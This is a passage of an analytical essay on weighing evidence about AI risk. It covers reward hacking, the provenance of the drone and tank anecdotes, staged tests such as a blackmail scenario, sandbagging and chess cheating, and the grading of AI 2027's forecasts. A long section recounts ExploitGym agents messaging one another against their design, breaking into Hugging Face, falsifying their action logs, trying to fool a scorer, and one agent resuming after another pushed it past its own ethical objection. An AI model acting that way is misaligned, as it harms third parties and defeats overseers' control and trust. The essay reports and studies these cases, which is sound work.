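Yudkowsky and Soares also say that friendly behaviour is weak evidence of what a model wants, because companies trained it until it behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that we could say the same of anyone. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everybody. Most of us don't worry, because we know that people rarely poison their colleagues. The cookies themselves are no reassurance, since a poisoner would bring them too. The two sides disagree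 about how likely the equivalent danger is with AI before we consider a model's behaviour. Barnett pointed in 2024 to the general record of technology, which suggests it is unlikely, while Yudkowsky and Soares rely on their theory of training.

It can be legitimate to count misbehaviour as strong evidence and good behaviour as almost none. Suppose a certain kind of sabotage appears in 2 per cent of tests if the alarming theory is true and in 0.1 per cent if it isn't. A reader who starts out 20 per cent confident in the theory should go up to 83 per cent after one case of sabotage, but down only to 19.7 per cent after one test without it. The reader still can't ignore the tests without sabotage, because a hundred independent ones in a row would lower that confidence to about 3.5 per cent.

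That proviso matters for Barnett and colleagues' point that millions of people use AI every day and hardly ever catch it plotting. Most of those conversations involve a few models with similar training, and almost none give a model a realistic chance to take over anything. They are good evidence that the models don't misbehave at random, but much weaker evidence about a system that behaves well because it has no better option.

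### Three explanations for the same misbehaviour

Barnett and colleagues compare alien drives with human ones, but a third explanation, that models cheat because training rewarded cheating, fits several of the cases at least as well. It doesn't require a model to resemble either a person or an alien. Programmers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the job, and Barnett and colleagues list it among the most plausible future risks.

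The table lists what each explanation seems to predict about models that researchers can study now. These predictions are reconstructions, so people who hold one of the views might word them differently.

| What researchers could look at | Alien goals | Human-like drives learned from text | Training that rewards cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of how a new model will act in unfamiliar situations | Often wrong, even from people who know its training well | Mostly right, if the forecaster asks what a person would do | Mostly right, if the forecaster knows how training was scored |
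| The form that misbehaviour takes | Some of it would make no sense as a human motive | Flattery, threats, prejudice and other familiar faults | Mainly shortcuts to a better score |
| A model whose training text contains no stories of scheming AIs | About as much scheming | Much less scheming | About as much cheating |
| A model whose training had no loopholes in the scoring | Strange goals remain | Human faults remain | Much less cheating, including on new tasks |

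Cheating by coding models is weak evidence about which of the last two columns is right. People cheat in exams, so a model could have learned the idea from text, and training could then have rewarded it. Both explanations can be true at once, which is another reason to test them separately. Flattery is similar, since people often flatter each other and users tend to rate flattering answers highly.

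A better candidate for an alien drive is the fascination with spirals that some users noticed in OpenAI's GPT-4o. One LessWrong reader cited it as an objection to the Mechanize essay. The fascination served no obvious human purpose. But models are trained on a great deal of New Age writing, where spirals are common, so even this example is ambiguous.

The first row is probably the most useful, because Yudkowsky and Soares call a mature AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict" while Barnett and colleagues say that you get what you train for. Before releasing a model, a company could ask both sides to predict what the model will do in a hundred situations that its training didn't cover, and then count how many predictions were right. People who think an AI's goals are unpredictable can't be expected to name them, but their theory implies that confident forecasts will often fail.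 If the forecasts nearly always succeeded, even as models became more capable, that would count against the alien theory.

The theory's defenders could say that only a mature AI's goals are unpredictable, and that current models are immature. They would then need to say what should change as models mature, and roughly when. Otherwise they have protected the theory from the test by disconnecting it from the systems it was based on.

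### Which predictions came first

A theory deserves more credit for a result that its author predicted than for one that its author explained afterwards, mainly because an explanation is so easy to adjust. The person who used the dog example listed several predictions that worried people had supposedly made about a decade earlier:

- AGI would arrive within our lifetimes.
- There would probably be no further "AI winter", a period when funding and interest collapse.
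- AGI would act as an agent instead of a mere tool.
- It would be a single system that could do many tasks.
- Companies and countries would race to build it and neglect safety.

The predictions on the list look fairly good now. Another participant thought most of them were in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but said that Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had made the main ones in the 1990s. When asked who had made the predictions, the person who wrote the list named Yudkowsky, Bostrom, himself and a few others. He then withdrew his own name because he had told people around him but hadn't posted anything online. He was right to, since nobody can check a prediction made only in conversation.

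The list also has the same weakness as the burning room, because someone who expects AGI to be wonderful could have made the first four predictions, and Kurzweil largely did. Those predictions count against people who thought AGI was a fantasy, and those people should admit it, but the predictions don't help much in deciding whether AGI will kill us.

The early record also includes failures. In the 2024 discussion, a critic recalled that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write an AI that improved itself, and had dismissed the neural networks that later succeeded. Critics in the earlier discussion also said he had put too much weight on clever algorithms and too little on computing power. A defender replied that algorithms had produced about half of the progress. Barnett and colleagues add that Yudkowsky and Soares predicted neither today's language models nor how easily companies would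 get them to act friendly. These misses count against Yudkowsky's understanding of how AI develops, but he could still be right about what a powerful machine will do.

Claims that something *can* happen don't deserve much credit either. MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, suggested that an AI could make money, be charismatic and do interesting things over the internet without a robot body. These claims have held up, but as a LessWrong commenter pointed out, a dull chatbot in 2025 wouldn't have refuted the claim that an AI can be charismatic.

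The third explanation in the table has the oldest written prediction. Wiener's 1960 warning about machines that learn from war games was about a badly chosen score, and it didn't depend on the machine having strange desires.

The human-like explanation has no such record in the Mechanize essay. All six items on Yudkowsky and Soares's list had already happened when Barnett and colleagues declared them human, so they were explaining data after the fact, as they accuse the book of doing. But they also wrote down two expectations that later events can test. The first is that the most plausible future risks have direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and reward hacking. A serious kind of misbehaviour with no precedent would count against this. The second is that people will be able to notice and correct problems while AIs are still in the middle stage. It would count against this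 if a serious kind of misbehaviour kept returning in stronger models after developers thought they had fixed it.

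## Check whether the evidence is an anecdote, a staged test or an incident

An observation can count for or against a scenario only if somebody actually made it. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missiles. In his account, the drone's human operator sometimes told it to leave a target alone, which lost it points, so it killed the operator. The Irish Times' *AI-controlled US military drone reportedly kills operator in test* (2023) presented this as a simulated test. Readers had little reason to doubt it, because Verdict quotes Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation".

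The Air Force denied running any such simulation. *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* (2023), from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, traces the confusion to a blog post about the talk, published by the conference's host, the Royal Aeronautical Society. According to Gizmodo, the society issued a correction saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson, quoted in The Guardian, instead said that people had apparently taken an anecdote out of context. That explanation is harder to accept, because "We were training it in simulation" seems to claim that a simulation took place, whatever the context.

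Hamilton also said that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He is right that a bad scoring rule could have this effect, as Wiener warned about war games in 1960. But a real simulation would have tested several things that the thought experiment assumes. The drone has to represent its operator as something it can attack, and it has to connect the lost points with his orders. The scoring rule must not penalize killing people on the drone's own side. The drone must also be able to fire without the operator's approval, although in Hamilton's story it starts out waiting for it. After the correction, the story is a conditional prediction, and each of those conditions is open to doubt.

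### The network that learned the weather

For more than thirty years, people who work on neural networks have told a similar story. Researchers train a network to spot tanks in photographs, and it works perfectly until they try it on new ones. The photographs with tanks had been taken in one kind of weather and those without tanks in another, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Gwern's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of the story and finds no original study behind any of them. Four of them show how much the versions differ.

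| Teller | The photographs | What the network learned | How the mistake came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, 1992 | Woods with tanks on a sunny day, and without them on a cloudy day | Shadows | The researchers took more pictures in the same woods |
| Gordon Rugg, 2007 | NATO tanks in Arizona and Warsaw Pact tanks on the steppes | Sunshine or gloom | A demonstration for the military went wrong |
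| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2008 | Camouflaged tanks on cloudy days, and plain forest on sunny days | Cloud | The Pentagon ran its own tests |
| Marvin Minsky, 2011 | Forest with and without camouflaged tanks | How somebody had developed the film | The researchers noticed within hours |

Several people who told the tank story admitted that it might not be true. Rugg called it probably an urban legend, and Yudkowsky said he had never found an original source. The Dreyfus brothers' article spoke of "the legend of" an early application, but Hubert Dreyfus left those words out of a book he published the same year. Later writers who give a source usually cite something fairly recent, such as Dreyfus, and the citations go no further back. Jeff Kaufman, writing as jefftk in *Detecting Tanks*, thought he had traced the story to the study behind a widely reused data set, but dropped the idea because the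 story was already in print by 1992.

The most likely origin of the tank story is a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a talk in Los Angeles. About half a century later, he recalled that the speaker had described a network that could detect tanks, and that he had suggested it had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern thinks the talk concerned work by Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall. The US Army later classified their reports, so they couldn't publish results that might have answered Fredkin. An earlier report from the same project describes processing that removes overall brightness from the images. If this is the right project, Fredkin's suggestion was probably wrong as well as untested, and other people repeated it as a finding. The evidence for this reconstruction is circumstantial, and Gwern qualifies it with "probably".

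The lesson of the tank story is still sound. Thomas Dietterich, who studies machine learning, photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Different bubbles formed on different days, and his program learned to identify the classes by the bubbles instead of the insects. Lecturers can use this documented mistake in place of the tank story. Researchers can also measure the problem. Gwern cites a 2011 comparison in which a program that had learned to recognise cars from one collection of photographs scored 57 per cent on that collection and 36 per cent on another. That drop is serious, but far short of the total failure in the legend.

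### Tracing a claim to somebody who was there

These checks would have caught both stories:

1. Find the earliest version and copy its exact words. "We trained it" reports an event, and "suppose we trained it" doesn't.
2. Ask whether the speaker was present. When Minsky told the tank story, he also described a network that could tell Bach's chorales from those of music students. He had looked at the scores himself and spotted that the network only needed the notes in one corner of the page. He could place the tanks no more precisely than "one of our research institutions".
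3. Follow the citations until they reach a record, such as data, a log or a report by participants. If ten articles all depend on the same retelling, they are worth one article.
4. Compare the versions. Retellers improve the dialogue even in true stories, but they don't usually disagree about which side owned the tanks.
5. Search for a correction, which may have appeared after the version you read.
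6. Ask what the people did and what the machine did.

In one of the best-known anecdotes about language models, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing because the model couldn't. OpenAI hasn't published the prompts or the transcript, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie.

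Retelling can even make a staged test look like an accident. A 2017 article describes a network that was supposed to distinguish dogs from wolves but learned to look for snow instead. The researchers had built in this flaw on purpose to find out whether people could spot it.

### A scene written to produce blackmail

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is a staged test. A model plays an assistant pursuing an objective for a company. It learns from an email that an employee who may stand in its way is having an affair, and it can use this to blackmail them. Researchers can run this scene many times and count the results, which nobody can do with Hamilton's drone anecdote. But the results only show how models behave in that scene, so their value as a forecast depends on how closely real situations resemble it.

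Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think the resemblance is rather poor. They note that Anthropic's researchers acknowledged in their supplementary material that the scene closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. In their view, the test shows that a model is capable of blackmail but is weak evidence of its propensity, meaning how readily it would choose blackmail with less encouragement.

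"Lessons from a Chimp" compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and people took this for an invented phrase. Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped for similar results from his own chimpanzee, Nim, recorded and tallied all of Nim's exchanges with his trainers. He found that the trainers had been giving Nim cues without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs begging for an orange.

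Summerfield and colleagues say other staged tests have similar weaknesses. In one study of whether models hide their abilities, the researchers told the models to give wrong answers and they did, which may show only that models follow instructions. In another study, models played chess against a much stronger program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. The figure for DeepSeek R1 was 8 per cent. But the researchers also counted unexpected moves as hacks, and an unexpected move may just be a bad one.

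They also suspect that some results sound alarming only because of the story used in the test. If a researcher tells a model to finish its task at all costs and also to shut itself down, and the model wavers, that looks like self-preservation. But the model might waver in the same way if somebody asked it to recommend one dessert and then mentioned that another was better. Researchers could run both versions and compare them. They could also restore the harmless option that the blackmail scenario rules out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model blackmails the employee in 80 runs out of 100 when it has no other option and in 2 out of 100 when it could write to his manager instead. The first figure would then mostly reflect the lack of other options, although 2 per cent would still worry any company with thousands of such assistants.

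Staged tests have a reasonable defence. Researchers who caught a model lying about insider trading at a made-up firm said their single example was only an "existence proof". One clear case, however contrived, is enough to refute the claim that no current model would deceive its employer. Summerfield and colleagues agree that the risk deserves serious study and object mainly to claims that go beyond the evidence.

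They also compare a model to an actor, whose convincing performance as a gangster doesn't show what the actor would do offstage. This is a good point about a model's goals, but it is less reassuring about what the model might do, because an agent that plays a blackmailer in a real company's email system still sends a real threat.

Whether staged tests are too contrived to matter also depends on how often people create similar situations by accident, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

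### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a "flag", data proving that it had got in. The agents were supposed to work alone, and OpenAI hadn't given them internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and by 13 July they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. They ran their own commands on its servers and obtained some private data.

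Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day. On 26 August it published a 37-page technical report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, published a separate investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026).

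Unlike the drone and tank stories, this evidence passes the provenance checks. The victim, the company responsible and outside investigators all described the same event, and the investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts of what agents did and wrote.

Nobody designed ExploitGym to tempt a model into attacking another company, but it shared two features with the blackmail scene. Many tasks could not be solved honestly, because the specified flaw couldn't yield the flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this is true of 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs. The agents were also under a kind of pressure, since they rarely gave up and some had enough computing budget to continue for days.

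OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any of its models. These tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The comparison is rough, but an agent given an impossible task seems to have been far more likely to end up on the board. This supports Summerfield and colleagues' point that closing off other options drives the result. It also shows that real work can close off those options without anyone scripting the situation.

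### What the agents were after

METR's investigators concluded that finding answers to pass ExploitGym was mostly not why the agents had searched Hugging Face's data sets, although Fortune (2026) had reported in late July that it was.

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, which led them to believe that an automatic scorer would check how they got the flag and fail those who had cheated. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and many joined the attack on Hugging Face hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

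In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood's summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) says that the reason agents gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn about the scorer. Some hoped to find solutions to particular tasks, and others wanted shared equipment or passwords. OpenAI puts more weight than METR on agents looking up solutions, although it also describes their fixation on the scorer. The two accounts overlap but suggest different remedies. Hiding the answers better would stop an agent that wants to copy them, but would do little about one that already has the answer and wants to control how it is marked.

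Both motives are forms of reward hacking, the third explanation for misbehaviour in the earlier comparison with alien and human-like drives. Nothing in the reports suggests that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face or escape from OpenAI for good. Greenblatt adds that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although many tried to falsify the records of their own actions. They meant those records for the scorer. In a representative example from the most serious cases, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a misleading description.

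Readers should be more confident about what the agents did than about why they did it. Summerfield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its decisions. Here the agents' actions support their written reasoning, since most of their activity on the board between the evening of 9 July and the attack concerned ways to fool the scorer.

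The investigation had limits too. It took six days, and OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove confidential material. The three investigators couldn't run the internal research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that accounted for the other 5 per cent. They say they can't rule out that it misled them.

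For judging how AI models in general behave, the 700 attackers are closer to one piece of evidence than to 700, because nearly all were copies of one model and they read one another's messages. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined in. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because it thought the next step would be unauthorised, then carried on when another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A few refused, and one of them called the break-in "clearly unethical".

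### Which premises the incident supports

The table takes the five numbered premises of the paperclip argument in turn.

| Premise | What the incident adds |
|---|---|
| 1. The system is much more capable than people | A little. The agents found security flaws that nobody had known about, but hacking is only one skill. |
| 2. It pursues a goal consistently | Mixed evidence. The agents kept going for days, but they also picked up goals from one another and lost sight of their own tasks. |
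| 3. Its goal differs from what people value | Good evidence of a gap between the score and what OpenAI wanted. No evidence of a lasting goal beyond the test. |
| 4. It gains resources and resists correction | Good evidence that agents gather access and passwords because these are useful. Very little about resisting correction. |
| 5. It prevails when people try to stop it | Almost none. The agents weren't fighting anyone for control, and Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. |

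The evidence on premise 4 is the most interesting because it seems to support one half of the premise and contradict the other. Some agents began collecting access and information for the group, whether or not it helped with their own tasks, which is close to what Bostrom and others predicted. But agents also agreed to crash or end their own runs so that the others could learn about the scorer, which looks like the opposite of self-preservation. Most instrumental arguments don't treat survival as valuable in itself, though, and the agents' recruiters seem to have understood this. They picked agents with little budget left, and told one that it had no score to lose because it had already seen the flag. An agent that still had something to gain might have refused.

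On premise 5, OpenAI had left out several protections that its customers' systems have. It says its usual monitoring would have caught the activity more than a day before the break-in, but this is a company's claim about its own product, based on tests it ran afterwards. The timeline is less reassuring, because a team had noticed messages between agents in late May, and the security alert that led to the discovery didn't come until 19 July. By the end of that day, agents had gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. People did eventually stop them, but these agents had been trying to fool a scorer, so the incident doesn't show how well OpenAI would have done against agents that were trying to avoid being stopped.

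OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". In Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Calling it a warning shot is fair, because it caused real harm and could have caused more. Saying it might be the last is a forecast about future systems, perhaps that they will hide their behaviour better. That forecast needs other evidence, because these agents made little effort to hide from people.

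One incident also can't show how common such behaviour is. METR's investigators didn't examine whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern or how training had produced it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log them systematically and have independent researchers investigate the motives behind the worst. A full log that also counted the runs in which nothing went wrong would let readers calculate how often incidents occur.

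### Models that have read about dangerous AI

The text that language models learn from complicates all of this evidence. Summerfield and colleagues point out that it is full of people who deceive others and seize power, and that models could copy them. It also contains decades of stories about machines that turn on their makers, and essays explaining why a real machine would. So a model that blackmails someone to avoid being replaced may be doing what the essays predict for the reason they give, or it may be imitating behavior it learned from those stories and essays.

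A model that resorts to blackmail because it is copying a story can do as much damage as one that works out for itself that blackmail would help. But instrumental convergence, if true, applies even to systems that were never trained on text about AI, and a model that imitates fiction isn't evidence for that. Similarly, a newspaper can cause a bank run by predicting one. The customers lose their money whether or not the paper was right about the bank's finances, so the run doesn't show that it was.

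The direct way to separate the two explanations is to train two models that differ only in whether their training text includes such stories, then give both the same test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model trained on the stories blackmails the employee in 30 runs out of 100. If the other model does so in 28, the stories hardly matter, but if it does so in 3, the first model was mostly copying them. An easier check is to change the plot, as in the dessert example. A model that is acting out a familiar story should behave differently when the story is unfamiliar.

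The Hugging Face incident provides some indirect evidence. OpenAI found that complex cheating and serious cases of agents communicating without permission both became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model. The run used reinforcement learning, which normally comes after a model has learned from general text, so the model had presumably already learned from the stories when the run began. The stories alone therefore can't explain the increase. OpenAI says that training reinforced the cheating, and it believes that the communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together. The stories could still have supplied ideas that training then rewarded. The agents sometimes called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective", which sounds like science fiction, but engineers use both words too.

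The incident also shows that a text can strongly affect agents that read it during a task. The agents spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist in OpenAI's version of the test, because a research paper had described one. OpenAI later built a test to measure how often a model attacks other computer systems while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's request. OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from the instructions alone.

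A drop of that size is hard to explain if the model is determined to break into things whatever its circumstances, and easier to explain if its behaviour depends heavily on the situation it seems to be in, as Summerfield and colleagues' comparison with an actor suggests. This only partly helps a company that uses such agents. It can write better instructions, but its agents will also read web pages, emails and messages from other agents that the company didn't write.

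## Grade a scenario that gives dates

Bostrom never gave a date for the paperclip maximiser, so nobody can check whether it is late. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives dates for nearly everything. Published in April 2025, it follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain almost month by month. OpenBrain's AIs take over its programming, then its research, and by the end of 2027 they are superintelligent. The story has two endings. In one the company slows down in time, and in the other the AIs wipe out humanity around 2030. Several supporting forecasts accompany the story, including a computer model of when AI would overtake human programmers.

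### What the year in the title meant

The five writers called the scenario their "best guess", which could mean several things. Eli Lifland, one of the five, explained in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that they wanted it to be as plausible as a story with that much detail can be. Its timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. (A median is the date that an event is as likely to beat as to miss.)

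By the time Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-writers published *AI 2027*, their median forecasts were later than 2027. Kokotajlo confirmed this in a post quoted in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. *AI 2027* puts the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that outdoes the best human programmers, in early 2027. Lifland's median was 2030, and the team's own model gave December 2028. The writers have since said that the scenario was faster than their medians but close to the year most of them considered most likely.

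The most likely year for an event can be earlier than the median, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are eleven equally likely futures. A superhuman coder arrives in 2027 in three of them, in 2028 in two, and in 2030, 2032, 2035, 2040, 2050 and 2070 in one each. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, and anyone who bets on 2027 loses in eight of the eleven futures.

Writing a story one step at a time tends to make it too fast as well. If a plot has twenty steps, each with a 10 per cent chance of causing a six-month delay, a writer who always picks the most likely next event will never include a delay. Yet the chance of finishing all twenty steps on time is only about 12 per cent, and the average total delay is a year.

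### Numbers, descriptions and an ending

| Part of the scenario | Examples | How to grade it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated quantities | A score of 85 per cent on a coding test by mid-2025, and an AI company worth $500 billion by June 2025 | Compare the number with what happened |
| Qualitative developments | AI assistants that can order a burrito but struggle to find users, and a Chinese government that merges its country's AI projects in mid-2026 | Judge whether the description fits |
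| The ending | AIs with aims of their own get rid of humanity | Wait, or examine the premises separately |

The ending has a date too, but if it comes true, no one will be left to grade it. It also depends on premises that the earlier parts don't test, since a company can hit every revenue target with an obedient AI. The writers don't consider all its details likely. Lifland gave a chance of perhaps 10 to 20 per cent that AIs would end up with the exact goal they have in the story.

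### The shape of the growth curve

The timelines model relied partly on METR's measurement of the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, such as 80 per cent. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person would need. In outline, the model starts with the current horizon, applies an assumed doubling rate, and calculates when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder. It adjusts for the gap between test tasks and real work, and for AIs that speed up AI research. It repeats the calculation many times with different guesses to produce a range of dates.

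The result depends heavily on whether the doublings get faster. If every doubling takes the same time, growth is exponential. The model also gave considerable weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before. The table compares the two for an invented case in which an AI starts with a one-hour horizon and its first doubling takes six months.

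| Horizon reached | Doublings | If every doubling takes six months | If each takes 10 per cent less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | 5 | 30 months | 25 months |
| 1,024 hours | 10 | 60 months | 39 months |
| About a million hours | 20 | 120 months | 53 months |
| Unlimited | No limit | Never | 60 months |

On the second curve, the AI can do tasks of any length after five years. The starting point also matters little. If today's horizon were really about a minute instead of an hour, the exponential curve would reach 1,024 hours three years later than it otherwise would, but the superexponential curve would reach it only ten months later.

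In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger and computational physicist titotal (2025) mainly targeted this curve, arguing that it lacked a good justification. Lifland had released an improved version of the model on 8 June, eleven days before the critique, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied. *The practical value of flawed models* reports that its author had also found the curve suspicious and had given it a probability of about zero when trying out the code.

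There is a case for some acceleration. Someone who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one, so the later doublings may require fewer new skills. And an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an unlimited horizon by definition, so if such an AI ever exists, the curve has to shoot upwards at some point. But we can't conclude from this that the curve is already bending, or by how much.

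The writers' main reply was that readers can see from even a flawed model where a forecast comes from, and critics have something specific to criticize. They had helped the blogger titotal with the critique, and titotal credited them. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of titotal's objections but argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

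They also had to correct a graph they had shared, because its curve didn't match the model. By early 2026, METR's 80 per cent horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that fits the story, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph. So the same data could show AI keeping up with the scenario or improving about a third more slowly, depending on which curve is used for grading.

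By August 2026, Lifland thought his own guess of 2030 had been better than the model's December 2028. He and his co-authors wrote that people disagree strongly about the superexponential question and that it can lead to "vastly different predictions". They now give more weight to a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

None of this discredits the scenario by itself. The writers had nearly finished it before METR published its measurements, so its dates can't have come from the time-horizon calculation. They added that calculation later as a justification, and readers who distrust it have only the writers' judgement to support the dates.

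### Marking the first year

Lifland and Kokotajlo marked the scenario's early predictions in February 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), from the group that the writers belong to, describes the method:

1. Write a detailed and concrete account of how you expect the future to go.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly following it, and if so, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the story.
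4. Move your forecast of the rest earlier or later to match.

They found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace and most qualitative predictions were on pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.

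The worked example here is a prediction about SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI models repair faults in real software. The scenario had the best score rising from 72 per cent to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. A simple way to express this as a pace is to divide the actual gain by the predicted one:

2.5 points ÷ 13 points ≈ 19 per cent.

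A grader who waited until December would have given the scenario a better mark, because the best score had risen nine points to 81 per cent by then. If "mid-2025" means August, the scenario implied a nine-point gain in a little under three months. The actual gain took about nine months from publication, roughly 30 per cent of the predicted pace. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, was far more generous. It concluded that every prediction for August had essentially come true by the end of September. They therefore took five months instead of four, a pace of 80 per cent.

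The result also depends on the choice of average. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on pace. The mean of all fifteen is 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent. Lifland and Kokotajlo got their lower headline figure by averaging by category, which they preferred because they consider computing power a less central measure of progress.

In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that newer data suggested about 75 per cent. The following month, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent, depending on the measures and the type of average. These figures aren't strictly comparable with February's, because the researchers had dropped some old predictions. These included the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, among them the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 predictions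 about computing power, which had gone fairly well. It therefore isn't obvious that the changes made the result look better.

### How a pace becomes a date

To convert a pace into a new date, count the months from publication to an event in the story and divide by the pace:

months until the event = months in the scenario ÷ pace.

In the story, AIs go from automating all of OpenBrain's coding to superintelligence during 2027. January 2027 is 21 months after publication, so at 65 per cent of the story's pace, the events set in that month would happen about 32 months after publication (21 ÷ 0.65).

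| In the scenario | At 65 per cent | At 75 per cent | At 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding fully automated, January 2027 | December 2027 | August 2027 | March 2027 |
| Superintelligence, December 2027 | May 2029 | November 2028 | April 2028 |

This agrees with the February estimate that the whole process would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But the calculation assumes that a pace measured over less than a year will hold for several more years. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the growth of computing power and of companies' research staff to slow, and adjusting for this moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Progress could also speed up if AIs begin doing much of the research, as they do in the story. The dates would then depend mainly on when AIs become good enough to help, and the average pace before that point may not predict the pace after it.

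The writers' own forecasts changed more than the marks did. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would sooner fire its human programmers than give it up, was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Lifland's median was January 2030, but he gave a 10 per cent chance that the automated coder would arrive after October 2070. Reporting only that the writers expect full automation of coding soon would leave out his uncertainty.

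### Ahead of schedule in November

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI must be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given this less than a 4 per cent chance. They now all expect an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress.

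The estimate covers one company and one quantity, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3, so it doesn't show that the scenario as a whole has gone from too fast to too slow. But in the two earlier gradings, a closely related quantity, how much AI speeds up software research, was well behind the scenario. Forecasters who overestimate a number one year and underestimate it the next probably don't have a good way to predict it.

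The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but worries that people are overreacting, and puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. This forecast also gives a date, so readers can check all of them at the end of 2027. If no such system exists by then, that will count against the November forecast, but not very heavily against thezvi, who gave it slightly less than an even chance.

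### How the marking can mislead

A vague prediction is hard to get wrong. In the scenario, companies "frequently" update their models by late 2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo counted this as correct because releases had become more frequent. One of their readers gave it a B or B minus because he had taken it to mean that a model would learn from the news every day or week. He thought they should have said how often the updates would come. The grading also covers a long passage about how companies train models to follow written rules. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that this passage was already true when they published it, so it can't earn much credit as a prediction.

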